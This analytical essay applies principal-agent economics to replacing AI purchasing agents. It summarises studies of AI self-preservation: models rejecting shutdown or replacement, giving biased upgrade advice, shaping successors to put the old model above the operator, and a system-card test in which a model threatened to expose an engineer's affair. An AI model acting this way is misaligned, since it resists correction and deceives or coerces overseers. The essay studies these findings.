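The threat of dismissal is more likely to deter an agent that reasons well, because it will see that misbehaviour may get it dismissed and take that into account. But such an agent may also be better at hiding what it does. If greater ability halves the chance of detection, the agent must lose twice as much from dismissal to be deterred.

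Hanson argues that agency is harder when agents are unique and can coordinate easily, when more of what the agent knows and does is hidden from the principal and from other agents, when information about outcomes is noisier, or when outcomes depend less predictably on effort. He also lists impatience and risk aversion in principals and agents, and a principal's ability to threaten more extreme outcomes.

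Similar agents may coordinate easily, but they may also be good at recognizing what each other is doing. That would help a principal only if they reported what they found. The item about extreme threats conflicts with the deterrence rule, which holds that dismissal deters an agent more when the agent has more to lose from it, and Hanson gave no explanation for the item.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied to Hanson in 2020, after consulting several economists. They thought the literature was compatible with Christiano's scenario but was little help in judging how likely it was. They argued that its models are brittle because each describes a narrow situation, and a small change in the assumptions can change the result. They also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, as people may with advanced AI, and found only two papers. Most models also assume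 that courts will enforce any contract the parties sign, which would not hold if AI agents became powerful enough to ignore courts and police.

Hanson's young ruler illustrates the last point. In 1483, Richard of Gloucester, the official protector of the twelve-year-old Edward V of England, took the throne from him. But advisers and generals have also deposed many adult rulers. Such cases show how badly delegation can go when nobody can enforce its terms, but they are weaker evidence that a gap in ability makes it worse.

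Carlier and Davidson thought AI might ease agency problems in one respect. Training a second person to do a job takes years, whereas copying a model is quick. Competition among AI agents could therefore be stronger, which could limit their agency rents, the extra gains that agents make from being hard to observe.

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked in a comment why an agent should earn such rents. He reasoned that if several agents could do the job, they would bid against each other until none earned anything extra. If agents earn rents only when competition is scarce, the rents seem to come from monopoly rather than agency, and seem not to apply to AI agents. The reply was that competition is almost never perfect, and that agency rents have a different source from monopoly rents. They come from delegation itself, as when an investment adviser seeks commissions at the client's expense. Dai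 still wanted a model in which poor monitoring alone produces rents.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's market, many identical firms hire from many identical workers, so nobody has a monopoly. Yet in the example above, a worker with a job is $5,000 better off than one without. The unemployed would work for less, but employers know they would shirk at a lower wage. Competition therefore cannot remove this $5,000 rent unless workers have another way to guarantee their conduct, such as a bond that employers could not unfairly keep.

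The $5,000 is also what the worker loses if dismissed. If competition removed it, the worker would have nothing to lose and would shirk. Cheap copying of AI agents may therefore lower their price and remove whatever stake they had in keeping the job.

### The two conditions

MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) describe the threat of dismissal as part of an implicit contract that no court enforces. The employee is supposed to do satisfactory work, and the employer is supposed to continue the employment if they do and end it if they don't. This works only if both sides want to do their part and each knows that the other will.

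Dismissal can discipline identical agents under two conditions. The agent must expect to lose more from dismissal than it gains by misbehaving, given its chance of escaping detection. The principal must also be willing to dismiss an agent it catches misbehaving, even though the replacement is no better.

It can be hard to give an agent something to lose from dismissal while keeping the firm willing to dismiss it. If a firm dismissed a human buyer who had spent years learning a manufacturer's parts and suppliers, both he and the firm would lose the value of that knowledge. This gives him a reason to behave, but it also gives the firm a reason to keep him. With the AI purchasing agent, the managers would have to pay the $5,000 for new connections and instructions, which makes them less willing to carry out the threat. The agent has a reason to behave only if it also loses something when they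 discard the old connections and instructions.

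## The case for several vendors or a model of one's own

The manufacturer's managers could keep several vendors and move work between them, count on the developer's fear of losing customers, or train a model themselves. All of these could work even if the model is indifferent to its own replacement.

### Comparing several vendors

A firm that already has two vendors connected to its ordering system can give both agents the same orders, compare the results and shift work to the better one. Comparing the results also helps the firm notice faults. Suppose the current agent overpays on 100 orders out of 1,000, and managers check every order on which the two agents choose different suppliers. If the second agent also overpays one time in ten, but for unrelated reasons, it will overpay on about 10 of those 100 orders, and the managers will catch at least the other 90. If it picks the same overpriced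 supplier on 80 of the 100, they will catch only 20.

The argument therefore assumes that models from different vendors have different faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that many researchers assume this without large-scale evidence, and they test it on more than 350 models.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied separate systems that share components. Their component-sharing hypothesis holds that systems built from the same training data or the same underlying model will tend to treat a given person the same way. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, they measured the extent to which separate systems all exclude the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably made the outcomes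 more alike, while the effects of sharing an underlying model were mixed and depended on how the researchers adapted it to each task.

With purchasing agents, the excluded party would be a parts supplier. A supplier overlooked by one manufacturer's agent can still sell to other manufacturers, but if every agent overlooks it, it has no customers left. A buyer who wants agents that behave differently should ask what data and base models its vendors have in common, since it can't tell from the brand names.

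### Why buyers may not keep up the variety

Even if variety helps everyone, each buyer may have a reason to give it up. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

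Suppose three candidates are worth $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 to whoever hires them. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by a fixed factor below 1. If that factor is 0.5 for a firm's own staff and 0.46 for the algorithm, the staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The expected value of a firm's hire is as follows.

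| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | $22,415 | $22,288 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $22,766 | $22,358 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but if both choose it, each is $57 worse off than if neither had. When the firms share a ranking, both choose badly if it is wrong, whereas with separate rankings the second firm evaluates the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under two fairly mild conditions there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm and end up worse off. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows all the traffic.

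The loss in the example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Firms may also have their own reasons to differ. Kim and colleagues cite a later model by Raghavan in which a firm can do better by using a different language model from its competitors, even a less accurate one.

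Manufacturers do not compete for parts the way these firms compete for one candidate, so the loss may not carry over to purchasing agents, but the incentive probably does. Each manufacturer that chooses the best-selling model takes business from vendors with different models, and if those vendors close, every other manufacturer loses an alternative.

### Rules that keep exit possible

Regulators have tried to make sure that customers can leave a technology vendor. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), excerpted by Unified Compliance, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside computing services that support critical or important functions. A language model that helped a bank approve loans would presumably count. The exit must not disrupt the bank's business, stop it from complying with regulations or harm its service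 to clients, according to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026). The bank must also test its written plan. Under Article 33, available on EUR-Lex, a European supervisor checks whether customers of the most critical providers can move their data and applications well enough to use their right to terminate.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for most federal agencies in the United States. This memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, usually called M-25-22, requires contracts to protect agencies against "lock-in", where switching vendors costs too much. Suitable terms include help with transferring knowledge, portable data and models, and rights to code and models produced for the agency. Agencies must also test the systems on offer as far as practicable.

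The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, added a clause for language models that took effect on October 19, 2026. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) links the clause to M-25-22, which the article still treats as federal policy. Contractors must support the export of government data in open formats and give 30 days' notice before replacing a model. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that if the government terminates a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor can owe up to 25% of the order toward the cost of removing the system. This moves some of the switching cost from the customer to the vendor.

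Practice may lag behind the rules. Garland (2026), in *The coming AI reckoning*, notes that agencies got ChatGPT and Claude for $1 each and Gemini for 47 cents, but that these deals generally left out the programming interfaces agencies would need to build tools that work with any provider. Garland fears that agencies will come to depend on these providers as they do on Microsoft. A former Air Force software chief protested the deals on similar grounds, but the Government Accountability Office dismissed his protests for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on lock-in.

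Suppose such rules cut the manufacturer's switching cost from $5,000 to $1,000 and, as in the earlier example, purchasing agents lose an average of $20,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The yearly value of being able to replace an agent once with an untested one then depends heavily on how alike the candidates are.

| Correlation | Switching cost $5,000 | Switching cost $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
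| 0 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| 0.6 | $200 | $1,150 |
| 0.9 | almost nothing | $80 |
| 1 | nothing | nothing |

Exit rules make it possible to switch agents, but they don't provide a better agent to switch to. At a correlation of 0.9, an exit plan that cost the manufacturer even $100 a year would not pay for itself through better agents.

A second vendor may still be worth having even if its model behaves the same way. DORA's exit strategies are meant mainly for cases where a provider fails or its service deteriorates. If a vendor goes bankrupt, the bank wants a replacement that works just like the old model, so similarity between vendors is an advantage.

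### Making the developer pay

Losing a contract costs the developer money, and the developer can retrain the model. Deterrence can therefore work through the developer, whatever the model's goals, even though the loss does not deter the model itself. Similarity can even help, because one correction reaches every customer who uses that model.

The US government has tried to use this kind of pressure. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate its principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains that if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency should be able to terminate the contract for default. The policy is evidence that a very large customer expects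 the threat of termination to work, but it does not show that any developer has retrained a model because of it.

Whether a developer gives in depends on what a correction costs and how many customers it would keep or win. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers, each worth $5,000 a year in profit, and correcting the favouritism would cost $3 million. Suppose also that half the customers who notice the favouritism leave. If a fifth notice, the developer loses $5 million a year, so it gains by making the correction. If only one in twenty notices, it loses $1.25 million a year. The correction would then take more than two years to pay for itself, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

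Customers can penalize a vendor only for faults they can observe. M-25-22 helps by requiring agencies that run their own evaluations to choose their own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor that could see the data might train its model to pass the test without fixing the fault.

When every developer's model has the same fault, customers who know this have no reason to switch, so market shares do not change. The developers' defenders can reply that the first to correct the fault would attract customers from all the others. Suppose two rivals also have 10,000 customers each, and a corrected model would draw away a tenth of them. The first developer would gain $10 million a year, more than the $3 million. But if the rivals could copy the correction and win their customers back within three months, the first developer would gain only $2.5 million, and each developer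 would do better to wait for another to go first. Customers must also be able to confirm the improvement, since any developer can claim to have made one.

Pressure from one customer can also change a model in ways that other customers do not want. The GSA clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that this could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the final clause left officials a little room to coerce vendors, though less than earlier drafts had. Most customers, however, have too little influence. A manufacturer that pays a developer a few thousand dollars a year can't make the developer retrain a model unless many others complain about the same fault.

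### Retraining instead of dismissing

An owner who can retrain an agent need not dismiss it. Employers can train people too, but a human buyer may sit through a course on fair purchasing and change nothing. The owner of a model can alter its parameters directly, test the result, return to the earlier version if the new one is worse, and install the repaired model in every job at once. Retraining pays if

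*share of the loss it removes × incumbent's agency loss > cost of retraining*

This rule does not depend on the correlation between candidates. If the purchasing agent's favouritism costs $40,000 a year and retraining would remove half of it, the managers can spend up to $20,000 on retraining for each year they expect to use the model, even if every other model on the market has the same fault. The cost of retraining depends on how much of the training the owner takes on.

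Training a model from scratch gives the owner the most control, including over the data. Mostly AI developers do this, although a few large companies with unusual data have tried it. Bloomberg built a 50-billion-parameter model for finance in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that computing for the main training run of its V3 model in 2024 cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Leading developers spend far more on their largest models. A manufacturer would not spend millions to save $40,000 a year on purchasing.

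Fine-tuning an open-weight model is far cheaper, and a firm with a few engineers can do it. "QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" (2023) describes a method that reduces the memory needed, and reports fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on one graphics processor. If such a processor rents for $2 an hour, the computing costs $48. Preparing the examples costs much more. If staff spend 15 minutes on each of 2,000 past orders, working out which supplier the agent should have chosen, and their time costs $60 an hour, the examples cost $30,000. At a saving of $20,000 a year, the firm recovers this in 18 months, not counting the cost of running the model and repeating the tests.

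A firm without such engineers can buy a customized model that the vendor fine-tunes for a negotiated price. This takes the least effort but gives the buyer the least control. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the GSA clause gives the government ownership of custom developments made for it, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the fine-tuned parameters unless the contracting officer directs otherwise, so an agency that forgets to request an exception may have to start again with its next vendor. The developer may also withdraw the underlying model, whereas a firm with an open-weight model can keep using its own copy.

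Federal agencies may find it harder to have anything built for them. GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* describes a rule, not specific to AI, that requires them to get senior officials' approval before seeking a non-commercial product.

In all of these cases the owner must know what good conduct looks like. If the manufacturer fine-tunes a model on its biased agent's orders without correcting them first, it will teach the new model the same favouritism. If it corrects only the favouritism that its audits catch, the model may learn to favour suppliers in ways the audits miss. If twenty manufacturers each fine-tune the same open-weight model, then under the component-sharing hypothesis their models may still share its faults. Training from scratch avoids this only if the owner uses neither the same data as everyone else nor the outputs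 of an existing model.

### The facts in dispute

The case for several vendors depends mainly on how correlated the behavior of different developers' models is, and also on how many independent suppliers there are. Customers can put effective pressure on developers only if they can detect faults in values and conduct as well as errors in answers, and if at least one developer has a reason to correct a fault that its competitors share. Fine-tuning can substitute for dismissal only if it changes dispositions that come from the base model, including in situations the owner never tested. Buyers would need these remedies less if the models themselves had something to lose by being replaced.

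## Whether an AI agent loses anything when its like takes over

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent steers orders to three favourite suppliers, and the managers threaten to replace it with another model. If the agent wants those suppliers to get the orders, it loses nothing when its successor favours the same three, but an agent that wants to place the orders itself loses that whichever model replaces it. Here "wants" means only that the agent tends to act in ways that bring something about.

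Philosophers call a goal "indexical" when it counts as achieved only if a particular agent achieves it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of wanting to climb Kilimanjaro, which a friend's climb does not satisfy. A model trained to be helpful might want the user to get help, whoever gives it, or it might want to give the help itself.

They also imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, each of whom is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Punishing Anna for something Betty did deters neither of them, and Anna may even confess to it so that Betty can carry on. Only punishing both would deter them. Two purchasing agents are in the twins' position if both want only for the same three suppliers to get the orders.

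### Adding shared aims to the deterrence rule

The earlier deterrence rule compared an agent's gain from misbehaviour with the chance of being caught times the cost of dismissal. Let *k* be the share of the agent's aims that its successor would serve, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The agent then loses only the remaining share, and it behaves if

*chance of being caught × cost of dismissal × (1 − k) ≥ gain from misbehaviour*

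The loss from dismissal now means how much worse off the agent would be if its successor served none of its aims. Suppose that loss is 40, the agent gains 10 by misbehaving, and the managers catch it half the time.

| Share of aims the successor serves (*k*) | Expected loss from misbehaving | Gain | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | yes |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | only just |
| 0.8 | 4 | 10 | no |
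| 1 | 0 | 10 | no |

At *k* = 0.8, the threat would fail even if the managers caught every offence, because the agent would expect to lose only 8. With the original audits, the cost of dismissal would have to rise from 40 to 100 for the threat to work.

Similarity can therefore weaken dismissal in two ways. A correlation of 0.8 between candidates makes selection harder by multiplying the effect of the switching cost by five, and a *k* of 0.8 multiplies the stake needed for deterrence by five. But one can be high when the other is low. Two models that misread the same catalogues have correlated failures without sharing any aim. The identical workers in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model each want the wage for themselves, so their *k* is 0 and the threat of dismissal can deter them.

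*k* also depends on which replacement the managers threaten to bring in. It might be 1 for a copy of the same model, 0.8 for a rival developer's model and 0 for human buyers with no favourites.

### Models trained to say what "I" refers to

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's idea of itself affects its willingness to be replaced. They fine-tuned five versions of each of five open-weight models, from the gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. Each version learned to use "I" to refer to something different: its weights (parameters), its running process (the "instance"), its model family, its goal or its preferences.

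The training material for each answer was 1,200 short exchanges, such as a question about identity and a reply that fitted the definition. Another model checked that no exchange stated or implied a wish, an intention or a value judgment. The versions therefore learned when they would "end" without being trained to mind it.

Hao and Ho then asked each version to approve or decline a plan to shut it down, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute. In one scenario, the substitute was an identical deployment running elsewhere, with the same parameters, memories, goal and preferences. In the other, it came from an unrelated model series and differed in all these respects. Both substitutes met the job's requirements. The figures below are averages over the five models and exclude answers without a decision.

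| What "I" refers to | When "I" ends | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | no system pursues the goal | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | nothing has those preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Weights | no copy of the parameters exists | 74% | 18% |
| Family | the family has no members left | 74% | 28% |
| Instance | this process ends | 11% | 5% |
| Untouched models | no definition taught | 47% | 58% |

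A model that identified with its preferences usually accepted an identical successor and rejected an unrelated one. For such a model, *k* is close to 1 when the successor is a copy, so the managers could threaten it only with a successor unlike itself. A model that identified with its running process rejected both successors because its process would end either way, so its *k* is close to 0 even for a perfect copy.

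Answers to another question support this reading. When Hao and Ho asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere was the model itself, the versions trained on preferences, goals and weights answered yes 83%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the instance versions never did.

The goal versions are harder to interpret because they accepted an unrelated substitute about half the time. The scenario doesn't specify whether another system is still pursuing the same goal, so, as Hao and Ho point out, the definition doesn't determine whether a goal-self would end, and the same is true of the family and preference versions.

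### What the untouched models chose

The models that had not received the training, which Hao and Ho call "base models", approved the unrelated substitute more often than the identical one. If that order held generally, similarity would not weaken deterrence, because models would approve a copy no more readily than an unrelated substitute. It would also mean that the large differences in the other rows came from the training. In fewer than 1% of their answers, the base models treated an identical deployment as themselves.

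But the reversed order comes from a single model, Muse, which approved an identical substitute in 16% of its answers and an unrelated one in 93%. Without Muse, the averages are about 55% for an identical substitute and 50% for an unrelated one. Qwen approved the identical substitute more often, by 83% to 61%, and DeepSeek approved the two at almost the same rate. Gemma approved every plan, which suggests that it had nothing to lose from dismissal. The gpt-oss model reached a decision in only 31% of its answers, and declined the plan each time. The untouched models have no common attitude to being replaced, so their average doesn't describe any of them well.

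Their attitudes may not be stable either. In a separate test, Hao and Ho asked models to approve a restart that would end the running process and start a new one with the same parameters. In the results for individual models, the untouched Gemma rejected this every time, although it had approved every plan to shut it down and delete its parameters. Hao and Ho report that instance training raised the rejection of restarts by 52 percentage points on average, but their figures for the five models give a rise of only about 32. For the substitution results, the averages agree with the figures for each model.

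A model's idea of itself may also be easy to change. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) lists possible boundaries for an AI's identity, including the instance, the weights, the persona, the lineage and a collective of several systems. According to Hao and Ho's summary, Douglas and colleagues argue that moving this boundary can change behavior as much as changing a model's goals, and they moved it using only a system prompt. If so, a vendor could alter *k*, perhaps unintentionally, by rewriting a few lines of instructions.

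### When the old agent helps to make the new one

An agent that wants its aims to survive has a reason to influence its successor. Hao and Ho told each model that it was developing its own, more capable successor and would retire once the successor was online, though a backup would be kept. The model could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, to put the model's instructions above the operator's, or to be a separate individual that followed the operator.

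| What "I" refers to | Successor as continuation | Successor puts the old model first | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |
| Untouched models | 4% | 0% | 96% |

The weights and instance versions chose a successor that followed the operator in about 85% of answers. A newly trained successor has different parameters and runs as a different process, so it could not be them by their definitions.

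In another scenario, no backup would remain and the model was the last holder of whatever it identified with. The family, goal and preference versions passed it on to the successor in 94%, 98% and 96% of answers, respectively. However, models without this training also kept their own preferences in 98% of answers, so the choice cannot be credited to the training. Keeping the present settings may look like the safe option.

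In Hao and Ho's scenario, the operator asks for a successor and leaves its configuration to the model, so they overstate the conflict when they describe choosing a continuation as going against the operator's instruction. The result still matters for dismissal, because an agent that shapes its successor can raise *k* for itself. In the earlier example, the threat fails once *k* passes 0.5. If the managers let the outgoing purchasing agent write the new agent's instructions, or pick the past orders on which to train it, the agent may be able to pass on its favourites and so avoid the loss that dismissal would otherwise bring.

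All these results come from models choosing between fixed options in imaginary situations. The models had no tools and could not act on their answers, and another language model read the answers and recorded the decisions. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, with a single random seed, so they cannot tell how much the results would vary between training runs. They also measured only whether a model would accept replacement, not whether it would do its work better to avoid it.

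### How commercial models respond to replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models as their developers released them. They gave each model test scores for an old system and a slightly better new one, and asked whether to upgrade. Each model answered once as the old system and once as the new one. If it advised keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second, its answer depended on its role, since the scores were the same.

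Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models reversed themselves in this way more than 40% of the time. Rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. In the old system's role, models often invented switching costs that they dismissed in the other role. Some did so even when the old system was a known security risk. Managers who ask their purchasing agent whether to replace it are therefore likely to get biased advice.

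Similarity to the successor made some difference. When Migliarini and colleagues told two versions of a Qwen model that the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one, reversals fell from 77% to 68% in one version and from 33% to 17% in the other. The larger fall is uncertain because that version's usual rate varied a good deal between runs.

Migliarini and colleagues also asked models, under their own names, to decide whether to accept a replacement, using published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Google's own Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though Claude had the stronger results. GPT-5.1 also favoured its own developer's successor. If these answers reflect the models' own goals, switching to another developer's model is a stronger threat than upgrading within the same product line. But the models also cited compatibility with existing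 products, which a human manager might mention too, and Migliarini and colleagues could not tell where the preference came from.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores, so its low rate of reversals may come from deference rather than from weighing the evidence. A model that accepts any challenger is easy to replace, but the threat of replacement would not make it behave better.

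Shared values do not always make a model accept its successor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, as the programmer Simon Willison quotes it, describes a test with a fictional scenario in which the model read emails showing that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs when the new system shared its values and was more capable, and did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

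The adjusted rule would predict the higher rate with a successor that had different values. The 84% rate suggests that the model still had something to lose when its values would survive, unless it doubted the emails or was merely playing out the story. The test also reveals a gap in the rule, which assumes that an agent can avoid dismissal only by behaving well. An agent with a lot to lose may try to stop the dismissal instead.

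Arbel and colleagues draw on a related experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behavior in AI systems. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. Migliarini and colleagues cite other researchers who think conflicting instructions may explain the resistance in such experiments.

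### Giving AI agents property to lose

If an agent cares only about an outcome, a principal might deter it by taking away something it needs to achieve that outcome. Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that people would own and AIs would run. Each corporation could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. An AI manager would control it through a secure digital key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100.

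Any AI with broad permissions could spend the corporation's money on its own ends, so Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share control only with AIs that share their goals. Whether a manager would trust its own copies depends on whether its goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the manager itself. A manager that wants users to get help, no matter who provides it, can safely share control with a copy, but one that wants to give the help itself would have to compete for the money with even an exact copy. Corporations that chose badly would run out of money and computing power, and those that remained would be the ones whose AIs work toward the same goals.

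Suppose the manufacturer bought its purchasing service from a corporation run by AIs with shared goals. If it ended the contract, all the AIs in charge would lose some income, no matter which of them had placed the biased orders. Replacing one AI inside the corporation with another would achieve little, because the manager would have chosen both for their shared goals.

This remains a proposal, and it assumes that AIs will respond to the prospect of losing money. Arbel and colleagues argue that they will, because AI agents already change their plans when a task becomes slow or costly. But an agent that works around obstacles during a task may not care what happens to its budget after the task ends. The proposal would also create the conflict of interest that Kolt warned about.

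### Which agents the threat could deter

Dismissal could deter an agent that wants the job for itself, even if an exact copy would take over. If the agent identifies with its running process, the managers need only threaten to restart it. A restart takes almost no money or effort, so the threat is easy to carry out. But the process may have little to lose, much like Fama's manager near the end of a career. If the software closes it every evening anyway, a restart at noon shortens its run by half a day.

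An agent that wants an outcome is harder to deter. The managers must threaten to replace it with an agent that has different aims, and they must be willing to switch despite the drawbacks. If the unwanted aim is the favouritism itself, they need a model that does not share it, whether they rely on deterrence or selection. For agents of this kind, deterrence therefore cannot make up for a shortage of different candidates.

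A buyer has few ways to find out which description fits a model on sale. None of these experiments tested whether a model does its ordinary work better under threat of replacement. The developers' documents don't settle this either. According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's published specification defines the assistant only as the participant the user talks to, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves open how Claude relates to the network that produces it.

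## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

Moving to another developer is often the most expensive way to dismiss an AI agent. The manufacturer's managers would do it hoping that a model built by other people has different faults. In the 1980s, some software engineers had a similar hope for programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors. They proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions at once and following the majority. If the versions failed independently, two of them would almost never fail on the same input.

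Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss it with each other. Programs that passed 200 random tests then ran on a million more, and Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

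Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. The paper's statistics imply that if programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255. Using programs from different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs also failed on all 323.

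The shared faults came from parts of the geometry that are easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent shared failures.

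In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the old specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. The 48 programs that passed the first tests failed together on 429 of a million cases, nearly four times the expected 115. The students' programs had failed together ten times as often as expected, although many of the 48 agent programs were closely related, such as those written by the same model in different languages. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which Knight and Leveson had not blamed for any of the shared faults they found.

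Combining versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. The manufacturer could likewise run three agents on every order, at three times the fees. But a firm that replaces one agent with another still has only one, so it doesn't get this benefit.

### Agreement on wrong answers

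Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a site that hosts open-weight models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Students would presumably also agree more often than chance, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

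At Helm's rate of agreement, a manufacturer that ran two agents on the same orders and checked only those where they differed would catch 40 of every 100 orders that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree more. The table shows how much each factor changes agreement, in percentage points. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
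|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same basic architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| One model a standard deviation more accurate | about +5.5 | about +1.4 |
| Both models a standard deviation more accurate | +13.5 | +5.0 |

On Helm, when two models from different developers are each a standard deviation more accurate than average, they would give the same wrong answer in about 74% of the cases where both are wrong. For two such models from the same developer, the figure would be about 76%. A buyer who considers only the best models therefore gains very little variety by changing developers. Choosing a less accurate model could add more variety, but it would also mean more errors.

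On HuggingFace's leaderboard, whether models make the same mistakes depends more on who developed them than on how accurate they are. All the models there have published parameters, while many on Helm are proprietary, so Helm is probably the better guide for a firm choosing among leading commercial products. But all the models on both leaderboards date from 2025 or earlier.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both failed on about 22% of Helm's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A firm that switched from one to the other would have changed developers but kept the same wrong answers on more than a fifth of the questions.

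They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to comparing suppliers. They measured how far each model's ratings differed from human ratings. For a typical pair of models from different developers, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same developer made no clear difference. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because any mistake in them makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

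In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked one of these models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case good judges would have rejected them too.

### Adjusting for accuracy

Accurate models agree whenever both are right, so a simple count of matching answers makes them look more alike than they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

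*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the pair agrees no more often than chance, and a score of 1 means the two models always agree.

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right and give the same answer 90% of the time. By chance, both would be right on 81% of questions and would share a wrong answer on 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3% and their similarity is 0.46. For two models that are each right half the time and also give the same answer 90% of the time, chance agreement is 33.3% and similarity is 0.85. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability 51–49 and 49–51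 between the same two options count as nearly alike.

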